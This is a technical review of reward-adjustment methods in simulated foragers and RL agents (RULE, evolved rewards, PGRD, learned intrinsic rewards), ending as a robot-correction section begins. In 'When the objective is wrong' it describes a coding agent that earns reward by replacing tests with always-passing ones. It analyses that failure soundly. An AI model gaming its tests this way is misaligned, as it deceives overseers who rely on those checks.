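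Poison makes breeding less likely, so generations take longer and RULE has fewer chances to correct rewards. But the creatures that collect the most poison lose the most births, so the remaining births are a clearer guide to what is harmful. Bailey expected RULE to respond more purposefully to direct harm than to the hidden disadvantage of collecting coins.

The survival rates do not support this. At the slower rate, 75% of populations survived with poison and 80% with coins. That gap comes from three extinctions in 12 runs against two in 10 and could easily be chance, though Bailey takes it as a sign that poison is the harder test. At the faster rate, 83% survived with coins and none with poison, a difference too big to be chance. The clearer signal did not help populations that died before they could act on it. Nobody could undo their extinction, which is also why irreversible mistakes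 matter in the theoretical dispute over correcting rewards.

Two statements in Bailey's results section do not match his summary table. He writes that populations stayed viable in all cases, but the table includes the 12 extinctions. He also writes that the eating coefficient rose when the coins were poisonous, but in the surviving populations it ended at an average of 0.24 (range 0.17 to 0.42), which is no clear change from 0.3. Both statements probably describe the example runs he plotted.

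### Was it the strength or the speed?

Bailey attributes the 12 extinctions to the faster rise in poison. The figure captions in his appendix fit this explanation, since they describe weaker poison at both speeds. But his summary table contradicts the captions by labeling the failed condition "stronger" poison.

If the captions are correct, the two groups differed only in how fast the poison supply rose. If speed made no difference, the chance of all nine survivors falling in the slower group would be about 1 in 6,000. In that case, though, Bailey reports no results for the stronger poison. If the table is correct, the populations that died faced both a faster rise and a stronger poison, which took four times as much energy and cut the chance of breeding to a tenth instead of a half. Either change might have been enough to kill them. Running the weaker poison at the faster rate and the stronger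 poison at the slower rate, and labelling both, would separate the effects of speed and strength. Until then, we can safely conclude only that RULE usually saves a population from the weaker poison when the supply rises slowly.

### Why the coefficient for poison stopped near zero

The program lets the coin coefficient fall as low as −1, which would immediately penalize a creature for picking up poison. In the surviving populations, however, it fell only to about 0.01, slightly below its final value for useless coins.

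RULE's method of comparison may explain this. A mother who picks up no poison receives zero reward from that component. If her inherited expectation is above zero, she falls short of it, and RULE lowers both the expectation and the coefficient for her child. With Bailey's step sizes, 25 net downward steps reduce the starting expectation to zero. By then the coefficient has fallen by 25 × 0.0114, from 0.3 to 0.015, close to the measured 0.01. After that, a mother who avoids poison no longer falls short of her expectation, so her births no longer lower the coefficient.

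If this is right, RULE can remove a poison's attraction but does not make creatures averse to it. The steering around poison that Bailey observed would then have to come from ordinary learning, through the children and years of life that poisoned creatures lost. Bailey does not separate the effects of RULE from those of ordinary learning, or discuss why the coefficient stayed above zero.

### Objects the creatures had never met

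In the earlier experiments, the creatures started with a coin-collecting habit. Bailey then trained a new population from scratch in a world without coins. Its reward function still had a coin component, but the coefficient was only 0.001, and the expectations for that component were random numbers between −0.001 and 0.001. Bailey calls such a component a dormant reward. He then introduced either ordinary coins or vitamins at the faster rate, with RULE on and gene evolution off.

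The creatures picked up a few coins by chance, but over 20,000 seconds the coefficient and the rate of collection both stayed near zero. By the end, the creatures were keeping out of the area where the coins fell. With vitamins, the coefficient began to rise after 1,000 to 2,000 seconds and reached 1.0 at about 15,000. The creatures spread out over the area where the vitamins fell and collected them quickly.

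Bailey does not specify RULE's step size for this experiment, but if he kept it at 0.0114, one upward step would multiply a coefficient of 0.001 by 12, and one downward step would make it negative. A mother who collected nothing would raise the coefficient if her random expectation was below zero and lower it if her expectation was above zero, so the effects of such mothers would roughly cancel out. A mother who happened to collect two objects would raise it, whether they were vitamins or useless coins. This favors the vitamin coefficient because mothers who find vitamins have more children.

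The same calculation shows why the number of runs matters. A few lucky finds early on might start a lineage that collects useless coins, at least for a while, and a population might also fail to discover vitamins. Bailey describes "two separate experiment runs", one with coins and one with vitamins, and reports no repeats. If each object had an even chance of catching on regardless of its value, there would be a one in four chance that vitamins caught on and coins did not. The result is more believable than those odds suggest because it agrees with the repeated runs, in which the coefficient started at 0.3 and then rose for vitamins and fell for coins. But those runs tested creatures that already had the habit, so they cannot show how reliably RULE starts a new one.

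Bailey's conditions for success also required that the creatures not learn to pick up harmful amounts of an unfamiliar poison, but he did not test this. They would probably pass, because they would have no habit to unlearn and the few that picked up poison by chance would have fewer children. However, the supply at the faster rate reaches 290 objects per cycle by the end of a run, so even an occasional pickup might do damage. Bailey also does not report which of the two vitamin strengths he used, so it is unclear how beneficial an unfamiliar object has to be before a population starts picking it up.

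### Rewards that are missing or cannot change

Coins and vitamins were new to the creatures, but Bailey had already given the creatures an action for picking things up, an input for the number of coins they held and a reward component. RULE only had to change a coefficient. It cannot add a coefficient for something important that has no component in the reward function, however many births occur. Robots that learn from human corrections can have the same problem when a feature that matters to the person is missing from their reward function.

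Bailey suggests two remedies. A designer could include many dormant components in advance, as in the experiment, but has to guess which ones will be needed. Or the system could add a component when it meets something surprising enough, though Bailey leaves open how to build such a system. It would have to decide what counts as one kind of event, which is easy for coins but much harder for something like crowding or a slow loss of soil.

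Rewarding surprise directly is an older idea. In novelty search, for example, an agent earns reward for behaving differently from its stored past behaviour. Bailey objects that such an agent may abandon a useful behaviour for a merely new one, and that the designer has still decided in advance that exploring matters most. He has not compared RULE with novelty search or similar methods, but says doing so would be useful future work.

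No replication, published critique or direct extension of the RULE experiments appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026, so all the results come from a single simulation. The closest recent parallel to a reward function that grows is *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which deals with training language models on tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right. Training on such tasks often relies on a list of scoring criteria. *EvoRS* represents the whole reward system as a program of connected scoring steps. During training, a designer agent examines the model's recent outputs and the rewards they earned, then revises the program. It can change both the criteria and the way scores are calculated and combined.

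In tests on writing and roleplay, all three judges rated this method's quality highest. It scored 2.1 points higher than the policy without it in writing and 4.8 points higher in roleplay. Li and colleagues also found that even a comprehensive reward system became unreliable if it stayed fixed. Their results show that changing the structure of a reward during training can be useful. But a designer agent that examines outputs has far more information than Bailey's foragers, whose only guide is which of them have children.

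Because the pain coefficient is fixed, RULE also cannot directly increase the penalty for an early death, but changes to other coefficients can still alter how much pain matters. At the start, a creature needed more than three coins to offset this penalty, but once the coin coefficient reached 1.0, a single vitamin was enough. Bailey set the penalty for being bitten as the eating coefficient times the pain coefficient, or −0.3. He does not say whether this penalty changes along with the eating coefficient. If it does, the weaker vitamins also reduced the penalty to −0.04, although bites did as much damage as before.

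The range of harms was also narrow. The vitamins and poisons changed energy and breeding chances, which directly affect how many children a creature has. Bailey did not test harms that come only after a creature has finished breeding. A poison that killed creatures then would not change the number of births, so nothing would cause RULE to lower the poison's reward.

### Right coefficients with wrong expectations

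None of the experiments starts with accurate coefficients and badly wrong expectations. This case is important because RULE always moves the two together, so it cannot correct an outdated expectation without also changing the coefficient. The dormant-reward experiment used random expectations, but they and the coefficient were all close to zero.

Suppose the eating coefficient is correct at 0.3, but the creatures inherit expectations at twice their proper level, which is the reward they get from eating at that coefficient. Each birth then lowers the expectation by 4% of its proper level and the coefficient by 0.0095. The lower coefficient also reduces the next mother's reward. If the creatures keep eating the same amount, the coefficient reaches zero after 32 births in a line of descent, while the expectation is still about 72% of its proper level.

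Selection would not help much at first. Well-fed mothers would have more children, but nearly all of these mothers would also fall short of the doubled expectation and pass on a lower coefficient. The population would lose its reward for eating even though food was as valuable as before. The eating coefficient fell in much the same way in the vitamin runs, but those creatures had vitamins to live on.

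## Foragers whose rewards are fixed at birth

RULE moves a child's reward in a direction that depends on its mother's experience. In the two simulations below, rewards mutate at random instead. The foragers learn throughout their lives, but their rewards stay fixed. A wrong coefficient can change only between generations, when a mutation alters it and the foragers that carry the altered version leave more offspring.

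### An inborn evaluation that guides learning

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, gave each forager two small neural networks. The action network maps what the forager senses to a move, and the evaluation network maps the same input to one number that rates how good the forager's situation is. A forager inherits the starting weights of both networks, but learning changes only the action network. The evaluation weights therefore have the same role as Bailey's reward coefficients.

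The forager's reward is the change in its evaluation from one step to the next. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt the experiment and published all its settings, so we can follow one step in detail. The world is a grid of 100 by 100 cells with plants, carnivores, walls, and trees that give shelter. A forager sees up to four cells in each of four directions. A plant produces an input of 0.5 when it is four cells away and 0.67 when it is three cells away. If the evaluation network has a positive weight for plants, a step towards the plant raises the evaluation, and learning makes that step more likely. If the weight is negative, the same step lowers the evaluation, so the forager learns to walk away from food, and it starves sooner if it learns this better.

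Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that a forager must be born with at least one evaluation. Learning an evaluation requires another evaluation to guide it, so if all of them were learned, the chain would never end. They expect selection to keep the inborn evaluation accurate, because an animal whose evaluation favours harmful actions will perform them and leave fewer young.

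Batali and Grundy also point out that Ackley and Littman had made the task fairly easy. The evaluation network received the forager's health and energy as inputs, and these two quantities determine which foragers reproduce and which die, so positive weights on both would bring its evaluation close to correct. The agents in Batali and Grundy's own simulations had no such inputs. In one of their worlds, each situation was a four-digit binary number, and an agent gained fitness when exactly two digits were 1 and lost it when three or four were. Some populations still evolved evaluations accurate enough for learning to improve their behaviour, though success depended on the world and on the design of the agent. The evolved evaluations were often systematically distorted, and many of the distortions made the agents behave better.

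### Survival with learning, evolution or both

Ackley and Littman compared populations that could both learn and evolve with populations that could do only one or neither. Those that could do both lasted longest, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. According to Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, the original comparison had no confidence intervals or significance tests. In their version, they ran each strategy 4,000 times, for at most 2,000 steps per run. The figures below are from their runs of foragers with neural networks.

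| Strategy | Mean survival (steps) | Median survival (steps) | Runs still going at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 888 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 844 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 799 | 3.3% |
| Random walk | 864 | 766 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 748 | 2.3% |

Adding learning to evolution gained 239 steps on average, while adding evolution to learning gained only 61. Evolution alone did worse than fixed random weights and even worse than walking at random, probably because the runs were short. A full energy store lasts about 333 moves and an average run only about three times that, so selection has few generations to weed out harmful mutations. Bailey's populations with a frozen policy also died out sooner when their genes could evolve.

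The success of learning alone is more surprising. Without inheritance, each forager's evaluation is random, so many foragers must have learned the wrong things. The explanation may be that the experiment measures survival by how long a run lasts, and a run ends only when the last forager dies. If learning helps foragers with good evaluations and harms those with bad ones, the foragers it helps keep the run going. The result therefore does not show that learning from a random evaluation helps the average forager.

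Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced both networks with short lists of weighted rules. These foragers survived for an average of 1,277 steps with learning and evolution, and 1,149 with learning alone. Both averages are higher than the neural foragers' average with learning and evolution. In runs of this length, the forager's design affected survival more than evolution did. But because the action rules and the evaluation rules changed together, it is unclear whether the new foragers had better evaluations or just learned from them faster.

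### Shielding

Over much longer periods, evolution can turn a learned behaviour into an inborn one. Suppose foragers learn to approach plants because their evaluation favours plants. Those born with a slight tendency to approach plants have a head start and leave more young, and after many generations newborns approach plants without learning to. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Ackley and Littman followed one successful population through its whole history, and they attribute its long survival partly to the Baldwin effect and its eventual extinction partly to something they call shielding.

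Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe shielding, in which a well-adapted action network protects a badly adapted evaluation from selection. Once foragers approach plants from birth, they have little left to learn from the evaluation. A mutation that makes the evaluation's plant weight negative then does them very little harm, so selection does not remove it. Shielding is an exception to the rule that selection keeps evaluations accurate, and it arises because selection acts on an evaluation only through the behaviour it produces. The Baldwin effect can itself cause shielding by making the evaluation less necessary.

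The foragers go on learning, however, and each step towards a plant now brings a small punishment. How long the good habit lasts depends on how strong it is at birth. The learning rule that Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo wrote for their rule-based foragers gives an idea of the difference. In a simplified choice between two actions, each punishing update lowers the log-odds of the punished action by

0.1 × (1 − p)

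where p is the probability of choosing it. At p = 0.99 the change is only 0.001, and it takes about 1,000 updates to bring the probability down to 0.5. Starting from 0.8, it takes about 44. (The foragers can rehearse one experience up to 20 times, so 1,000 updates might need only about 50 experiences.) A forager with a very strong inborn habit may die of old age before learning has done any damage, while one with a weaker habit soon loses it.

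A population could therefore carry a harmful evaluation for many generations and still look healthy. If its inborn habits later weakened, or its members began to live longer, learning would start to undo the behaviour that had kept them alive. Shielding could lead to extinction in this way, but the calculation uses a different learning rule from the 1992 foragers' and does not reconstruct what happened to them. The evidence for shielding in this experiment also comes from a single population. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo leave shielding for future work because the original effects appeared in runs of more than three million steps and their own runs stopped at 2,000.

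### Foragers that inherit only a reward

Shielding needs good inborn actions, and the simulated foragers in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) have none. Each newborn starts with its own random policy network and has to learn everything from the reward function it inherits. A wrong coefficient therefore affects the behaviour of the forager that carries it, unlike in Bailey's world, where the policy is shared.

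The reward at each step is

r = w_food · n + 0.01 · w_act · |a|

where n is the number of foods eaten, |a| is the strength of the forager's motor output, and w_food and w_act are the coefficients for food and movement. Runs with a second kind of food have a third coefficient. Normal food gives 1 unit of energy and poor food gives 0.2. Poisonous food takes away 0.4 according to the description of the environment, but 0.6 according to the results section. A forager has to eat a normal food at least once every 500 to 1,000 steps to maintain its energy. Foragers with more energy are less likely to die and more likely to have a child.

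A child inherits its parent's coefficients, with a random number from a Cauchy distribution added to each. Half of these mutations are smaller than 0.02, but about one in 80 is larger than 1. The program keeps every coefficient between −10 and 10. The first foragers had coefficients close to zero. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

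The food coefficient became positive in nearly all foragers, and in most it exceeded 4. Births and deaths alone produced a sensible reward for eating. The movement coefficient ended slightly below zero in three runs, which encourages foragers to save energy. In the other two it became strongly positive, although a forager can then earn reward just by moving around. With a motor output of 50, a movement coefficient of only 0.1 would earn a forager a total reward of 50 over 1,000 steps. An average forager eats about one food in that time, which earns it 4 at a food coefficient of 4. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that the reward for movement gets newborns to explore before they find their first meal.

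### Poor food, poison and abundance

When the world also contained poor food, the coefficient for normal food was always strongly positive, but the one for poor food was mainly negative in some runs and positive in others. A negative value is odd because poor food still provides energy, but Kanagawa and Doya suggest that it may help foragers pass over poor food in favour of normal food.

More strangely, the reward coefficient for poison ended up positive in most runs, so the foragers were rewarded for eating something that reduced their energy. They survived anyway, and normal food still brought them more reward than poison did.

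The poison was probably too mild to stop the foragers from eating it. The world held up to 120 normal foods, which gave 1 unit of energy each, and 40 poisonous ones, which took away 0.4. A forager that ate both in that proportion would lose 13% of the energy it got from normal food, or 20% if each poison took away 0.6. The weaker poison in Bailey's experiment took half of a newborn's energy and halved the chance of breeding, so selection against eating it was far stronger.

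A coefficient under little selection drifts. If n mutations build up in a line of descent, their total has a typical size of 0.02 × n, or 7 after 350 generations, ignoring the limits at −10 and 10. Foragers in the same run often share ancestors, so their coefficients can all end up on the same side of zero. With five poison runs, as in the basic experiment, chance alone would make four or five of them positive 19% of the time. A positive coefficient in most runs is therefore weak evidence that a reward for eating poison is useful. Kanagawa and Doya likewise conclude that evolution mainly follows the reward for normal food, while the less important rewards drift in many directions.

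Plentiful food had a similar effect. In a smaller world with the same food supply, foragers lived for 120,668 steps on average, compared with 6,310 in the basic world. Their food coefficient was slightly positive and rarely large, and their movement coefficient showed no clear tendency. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to weak selection, since nearly every forager found enough to eat. Longer lives also mean fewer births: over ten million steps, a population of 140 with the shorter lifespan has about 230,000 children, while even a population of 200 with the longer one has only about 17,000. A population that has always had plenty of food may therefore enter its first famine with rewards that have undergone little selection.

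The movement coefficient was more consistent when the food supply kept moving from one corner of the world to another. It was mostly negative in all five runs, although the foragers lived about as long as in the basic world. Kanagawa and Doya argue that foragers moving at random can easily survive on evenly scattered food, so learning matters more when the food is concentrated in one area. However, almost no rewards evolved when the food was concentrated at the centre of the world and stayed there.

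### Random mutations and directed steps

The Price equation, a standard identity in evolutionary biology, separates the two ways in which the average coefficient w of a population can change from one generation to the next:

change in average w = Cov(w, offspring) / average offspring + average change from parent to child

The first term measures selection and is negative if foragers with high coefficients have fewer children. The second term is zero for random mutations, because upward and downward changes cancel out on average. Under RULE, the second term accounts for most of the change.

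Suppose three foragers have coin coefficients of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The more they value coins, the more they are distracted from food, so they have two children, one child and none, respectively. Selection alone lowers the average coefficient from 0.3 to 0.233 in one generation, almost six times as far as RULE could move it with a step of 0.0114. But if all three start at 0.3, selection can't change the average until mutations create differences, whereas RULE can start changing it at the first birth.

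Random mutations can produce a strong aversion to poison, whereas in Bailey's experiment RULE only brought the coefficient close to zero. But most runs with random mutation ended with a reward for eating poison. The two experiments differed in how harmful the poison was and in whether the foragers learned separately, so these results do not show that RULE's directed steps are better in general. A fairer test would run both methods in the same world, with a separate policy for each forager.

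Such a test would also have to include a real risk of extinction. Kanagawa and Doya chose rates of energy use at which none of ten trial populations died out. When they doubled the energy needed to move, all ten died out. Their main runs show which rewards evolve when a population has hundreds of generations to adapt, but include no sudden change that makes a useful habit deadly.

A mutation can give a child a better reward coefficient than its parent had, but the child keeps that coefficient for life, so more generations would still not produce a reward that changes with age. Kanagawa and Doya note that a reward for movement may help a newborn explore but can disrupt the behaviour of an adult that already knows how to forage. They suggest letting rewards develop between childhood and adulthood.

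## A single agent that adjusts its own reward during its life

Bailey's foragers could change their coefficients only by having children, and the foragers in the other two simulations kept theirs for life. A lone agent can correct its own coefficients if it has a second measure of success that does not depend on them. Survival was that measure for Bailey's populations, but here a designer supplies it as a formula. This formula is the agent's objective reward, which scores its behaviour by what the designer wants. The agent chooses its actions using a separate internal reward, a distinction Bratman, Singh and colleagues draw in *Strong Mitigation*. It moves the coefficients of the internal reward in whichever direction brings more objective reward.

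### Why the two rewards should differ

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed why a designer's score can be a poor choice of reward for an agent, even when it judges behaviour correctly. Their simulated agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its score went up by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to the score, but the agent could not eat while it was thirsty.

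They tried 3,240 internal rewards over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward that beat the best score-only reward also penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalty sizes worked. Some other rewards made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent ate too little.

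The score was not wrong. With unlimited time, an agent would have learned from it that drinking makes eating possible. The thirst penalty reduced how much of this the agent had to learn, wherever the food and water were. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues add that the best internal reward can never do worse than the objective reward, because the objective reward is one of the candidates. This guarantee covers only the best candidate, which a search may not find.

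Limited planning is another reason to separate the two rewards. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) simulated a bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors. One worm lies at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The objective reward is 1 per worm. If the bird plans only three steps ahead and the worm is six steps away, the bird finds no reward on any path it considers, so it moves at random.

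Sorg and colleagues added an internal reward for doing things the bird had not done recently. It equals 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action it last took two steps ago earns 0.5, and one it last took ten steps ago earns 0.9. This gives the bird a reason to keep moving through the corridors even when no worm is within its planning range. At some planning depths, this bird did at least as well as one that used the objective reward and planned two steps further ahead. Birds that could plan at least eight steps ahead gained nothing from the internal reward, because they could always find a path to the worm.

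The benefit was much larger when the bird could not see the worm until reaching it. A bird using the objective reward then ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, whereas it would have eaten one every 167 steps by moving at random. With the best internal reward, the bird ate one every 13 steps. A bird that could also keep track of where it had already looked ate one every 9 steps.

### The gradient update

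In these experiments, the researchers found the internal rewards by testing many candidates, each over a long run. Sorg, Singh and Lewis replaced this search with PGRD (Policy Gradient for Reward Design), an algorithm that changes the coefficients while the agent acts (*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, 2010). To their knowledge, it was the first algorithm to improve a reward function during a single agent's lifetime.

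At each step, the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead using its internal reward and gives each action a a planned score Q(a). It then chooses an action with a probability proportional to e^(τQ(a)). The number τ sets how strongly it favours the action with the highest score. After acting, it receives an objective reward r and makes three calculations for each coefficient θ:

g = τ × (q(a) − average q)

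z ← κz + g

θ ← θ + η(r·z − λθ)

Here q(a) is how much the score of the chosen action would rise per unit increase in θ. Without planning, this is the amount of the component that the action gives; with planning, it is the discounted amount the agent expects along its planned path. The average is over all available actions, weighted by their probabilities. (The paper omits these weights from the formula, but the derivative requires them.) A positive g means a higher θ would have made the chosen action more likely.

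The trace z adds up the recent values of g, so that an action can still get credit for a reward that arrives several steps later. The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the trace fades. If the objective reward r is high, the update moves the coefficients so that the recent actions become more likely. The step size is η, and λ pulls every coefficient gently towards zero so that none grows without limit. (Sorg and colleagues write α for the step size and β for the fading, letters that have other meanings in RULE.)

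Suppose an agent that doesn't plan ahead can either eat or pick up a coin, and each action gives one unit of its component. The internal coefficients are 0.2 for food and 0.3 for coins. With τ = 4, the agent picks up the coin 60% of the time. The designer's objective gives 1 for eating and 0 for picking up a coin. Let η be 0.01 and λ be 0, and let the trace start empty.

If the agent eats, r is 1. Then g = 4 × (1 − 0.4) = 2.4 for food and g = 4 × (0 − 0.6) = −2.4 for coins. The food coefficient rises to 0.224 and the coin coefficient falls to 0.276, so the chance of picking up a coin next time drops from 60% to 55%.

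If the agent picks up the coin instead, r is 0 and neither coefficient changes. But the trace now holds 1.6 for coins, so if the agent eats on the next step, the coin will share the credit even though picking it up didn't help the agent eat. With κ = 0.9, the coin coefficient then falls by 0.0096 instead of 0.024. The trace is still useful because the bird has to walk down a corridor before it can eat, and without a trace the walking would get no credit.

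If the coins are poisonous and the objective subtracts 1 for each, picking one up lowers the coin coefficient by 0.016. Ordinary learning with a fixed coefficient did not detect this harm, and neither did RULE's comparison within one life. The gradient update detects it because r does not depend on the internal coefficients.

### Tests with a bird and a robot arm

Sorg and colleagues tested the update on a version of the corridor world in which one move in ten fails. The bird could see the worm, learned a map of the grid as it went, and started with the objective as its internal reward. At every planning depth below six, birds that adjusted their reward ate more worms than birds that did not. Both groups learned the map, so it does not explain the difference. At depth six, the bird could plan all the way to any worm, and adjusting the reward brought no benefit.

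When the reward had a separate coefficient for every combination of observation and action, birds at every planning depth approached the best possible result within about 5,000 steps. When it had only a few components, based on how recently the bird had visited a place or taken an action there, birds that planned three to five steps ahead got there faster, but those that planned less levelled off at fewer worms. An agent can correct a small set of coefficients more quickly, but the set may not be able to represent a good enough reward.

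In another test, the birds' map wrongly omitted the walls between the corridors and was never corrected. Sorg and colleagues had proved that an internal reward with enough coefficients can be set to make up for any error in the map. The birds eventually reached the best result at every depth, but learning took more than ten times as long. Birds that ignored the map learned fastest. A wrong map can therefore leave the agent with a strange-looking internal reward that happens to produce the right behaviour, and anyone who later corrected the map would have to correct the reward again.

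The method also helped when the birds could not see distant worms. It helped in Acrobot too, a standard test in which a two-part arm must swing its tip above its shoulder using only a motor at the elbow. In that test, an agent that planned six steps ahead and adjusted its reward did better than one that adjusted its reward without planning, and both beat agents with the fixed objective.

These results are averages over 36 to 260 trials, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. But for the bird, the researchers tried many step sizes and rates of fading at each planning depth and used the best, which an agent with only one life cannot do. Neither the objective nor the world's rules changed during a run, so the experiments show only that an agent can find a reward suited to its own limitations, which is easier than keeping up with a changing world. The proof that the coefficients settle down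 requires a step size that shrinks towards zero, which would make the agent respond more and more slowly to later changes. The experiments used a fixed step size, which avoids this problem, but the proof does not cover that case.

### Agents that learn instead of planning

PGRD needs an agent that plans, because it calculates how the coefficients affect the plan. Most deep reinforcement learning agents instead train a policy network directly. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the idea to these agents. The internal reward is also a neural network, whose coefficients are thousands of connection weights, so nobody can read off a value such as 0.3 for a coin.

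The agent first updates its policy using the sum of the objective and internal rewards. It then works out how a small change in the internal reward would have altered that update, and whether the altered policy would have earned more objective reward. In symbols, with J for the objective return and w′ for the weights of the updated policy, it follows

dJ/dθ = dJ/dw′ × dw′/dθ

The first factor is how the policy affects the objective, and the second is how the internal reward affects the policy. The internal reward is never used to measure success.

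On 15 Atari games, agents with a learned internal reward outscored ordinary ones in every game, and by more than 10% in nine. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because Zheng and colleagues tried 24 settings for the internal reward in each game and reported the best, while the ordinary agents kept their default settings. Their tests on five simulated walking and running bodies are more convincing, because they did not tune the settings to each body. In these tests, the agents received the objective reward only once every 20 steps. Learning an internal reward improved performance with four of the bodies and worsened it with the fifth, a four-legged one called Ant.

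Zheng and colleagues also trained policies for the same bodies on the internal reward alone. Three of the five policies did about as well as those trained on both rewards, one did better, and one did worse. The internal reward had come to contain much of the information about the objective that the policy needed, but only because it was still being trained on the objective.

### When objects swap values

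In a follow-up, *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) tested a learned reward in a world that changes during the agent's life. The agent moves around a five-by-five room with three objects, A, B and C. An episode ends when the agent touches an object or after ten steps. At first A gives an objective reward of 1, B gives −0.5 and C gives −1. A and C swap values every 250 episodes, so a lifetime of 1,000 episodes includes three swaps.

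Each agent begins life with a random policy and learns only from the internal reward. The reward network has a memory that covers the agent's whole life, including the objective rewards it has received, so it can reward touching A early in life and punish it later. Zheng and colleagues trained this network over many lifetimes to maximise the objective reward over a whole life, then used it to train new agents.

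After a swap, these agents recovered faster than agents that learned directly from the objective reward. A few episodes before the swap, the internal reward turned negative for the behaviour that still earned the most objective reward. The policy became more random, which made it easier to change after the swap. Reward networks without memory did much worse.

The reward network needed a great deal of training to do this. Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the network 200,000 times. They don't report the total number of lifetimes, but it can be estimated from their settings. Each update uses about 20 steps of experience, and a lifetime has at most 10,000 steps, so one lifetime can supply at most 500 updates. Training therefore took at least 400 rounds of 64 lifetimes, or 25,600 lifetimes, with nearly 77,000 swaps.

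The new agent's reward changes during its life, but the rule for changing it comes from thousands of earlier lives in which the same two objects swapped values at the same times. If a swap didn't happen when it was due, the negative reward given beforehand would make the agent give up a good habit unnecessarily. If B became valuable, the agent might never discover this, because B had been bad throughout training and the internal reward would probably discourage touching it. Zheng and colleagues did not test either change.

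They did test changes to the agent, in a related world with the same three objects. The learned reward still worked when they reversed the agent's movements or used a different learning algorithm. A policy carried over from earlier lives did poorly with the reversed movements. With the original controls, however, a policy network with lifelong memory did better than the learned reward, because it had already learned how to move around.

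An agent that can observe a correct objective reward soon after acting may therefore not need to change any coefficients. For example, in one task in *Emergent Models* (2026), every object in a simulated world switches from food worth +1 to poison worth −1 and back again. The agent receives the reward as one of its inputs, so it can occasionally taste an object and then chase or avoid the rest depending on the reward.

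### Recent work on learned rewards

Later methods have kept the same two-level structure, in which an upper level adjusts the reward and a lower level learns from it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups the 2018 method with others of this kind. It notes that one of them, a 2020 method by Hu and colleagues, has no theorem guaranteeing that the best policy under the true reward stays the best under the adjusted one.

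*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), the most informative recent test, used a search to combine four general-purpose drives into an internal reward. This reward helped a standard learning algorithm on the tasks used in the search and on one new task. On the new task, it beat both the task reward alone and a reward for novelty, but a reward that already specified which events mattered there did better still.

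The researchers then gave the agent a reset action that had not existed during the search. With the searched reward, learning collapsed and the agent did worse than with the task reward alone. Perhaps resetting let it collect the same internal reward repeatedly without finishing the task. The result shows that a reward that helps on familiar tasks can fail badly after one small change in what the agent can do. It does not show that an online method would fail the same way, because this search took place before the agent's life. An agent running PGRD would at least see its objective reward fall and could start lowering the coefficients responsible.

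### When the objective is wrong

The gradient update can repair an internal reward because it treats the objective as correct. Suppose the coins in the earlier example are poisonous, but the designer's objective mistakenly gives 1 for a coin and 0 for eating. From the same starting point, the coin coefficient rises by 0.0096 per step on average, whereas it would fall by the same amount under the correct objective. The designer would see the objective return rise in both cases.

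An online essay, *Reward Function Design*, gives a more realistic example. An agent earns points when its code passes a set of tests, but it can also earn them by replacing the tests with ones that always pass. If the agent adjusted its internal reward to maximise those points, it would learn to value whatever led it to tamper with the tests.

A better internal reward can also make a wrong objective more dangerous. If the worms in the corridors were poisonous but the objective still counted each one eaten as a success, the bird that could not see them from a distance would eat one about every 116,000 steps with the objective as its reward. With the best internal reward, it would overcome the limitations that had protected it and eat one every 13 steps.

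A correct objective helps only if the agent can observe it in time. PGRD's trace keeps 37% of an action's credit after 100 steps when κ is 0.99, but only about 0.004% after 1,000. If a poison takes effect that late, PGRD will attribute the illness almost entirely to whatever the agent was doing just before the symptoms began. Death is even harder to handle, because PGRD maximises the average reward over an unlimited future, and if the agent can die permanently, that average is zero whatever its coefficients are. A designer whose goal is too vague to write as a formula cannot use PGRD at all, though a person might still judge the agent's behaviour directly.

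Correcting the objective later may not be enough. If the coefficients are limited to between −1 and 1, as in the bird experiments, the agent in the example eventually reaches 1 for coins and −1 for food under the wrong objective. It then eats only about once in 3,000 choices. After the designer corrects the objective, the agent hardly ever receives the reward for eating, so it would need roughly 10,000 choices to get back to even odds. If the corrected objective also subtracted 1 for each coin, recovery would still take about 5,000 choices. The agent would receive that penalty almost every time, but each penalty would barely change the coefficients, because g is close to zero for an action that the agent nearly always takes. With τ = 100, the value in the bird experiments, the agent would practically never eat again.

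The λ term would help by pulling the coefficients back towards zero, but Sorg and colleagues set it to 0 in their bird experiments. The learned reward in the swapping-objects experiment avoided the problem by making the policy more random before each change. It could do this because the changes came on a schedule, whereas a designer who discovers a mistake in the objective usually hasn't warned the agent that a change is coming.

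## Robots that revise reward weights when a person corrects them

PGRD needs an objective that a designer can write as a formula. Few people could write one for how a robot should carry their coffee mug, but most would notice if it carried the mug too high, and they could push the arm down. A push is a much cruder signal than an objective reward. It comes only when someone is watching and decides to step in, and the robot has to work out what the person objected to.

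### A push as evidence

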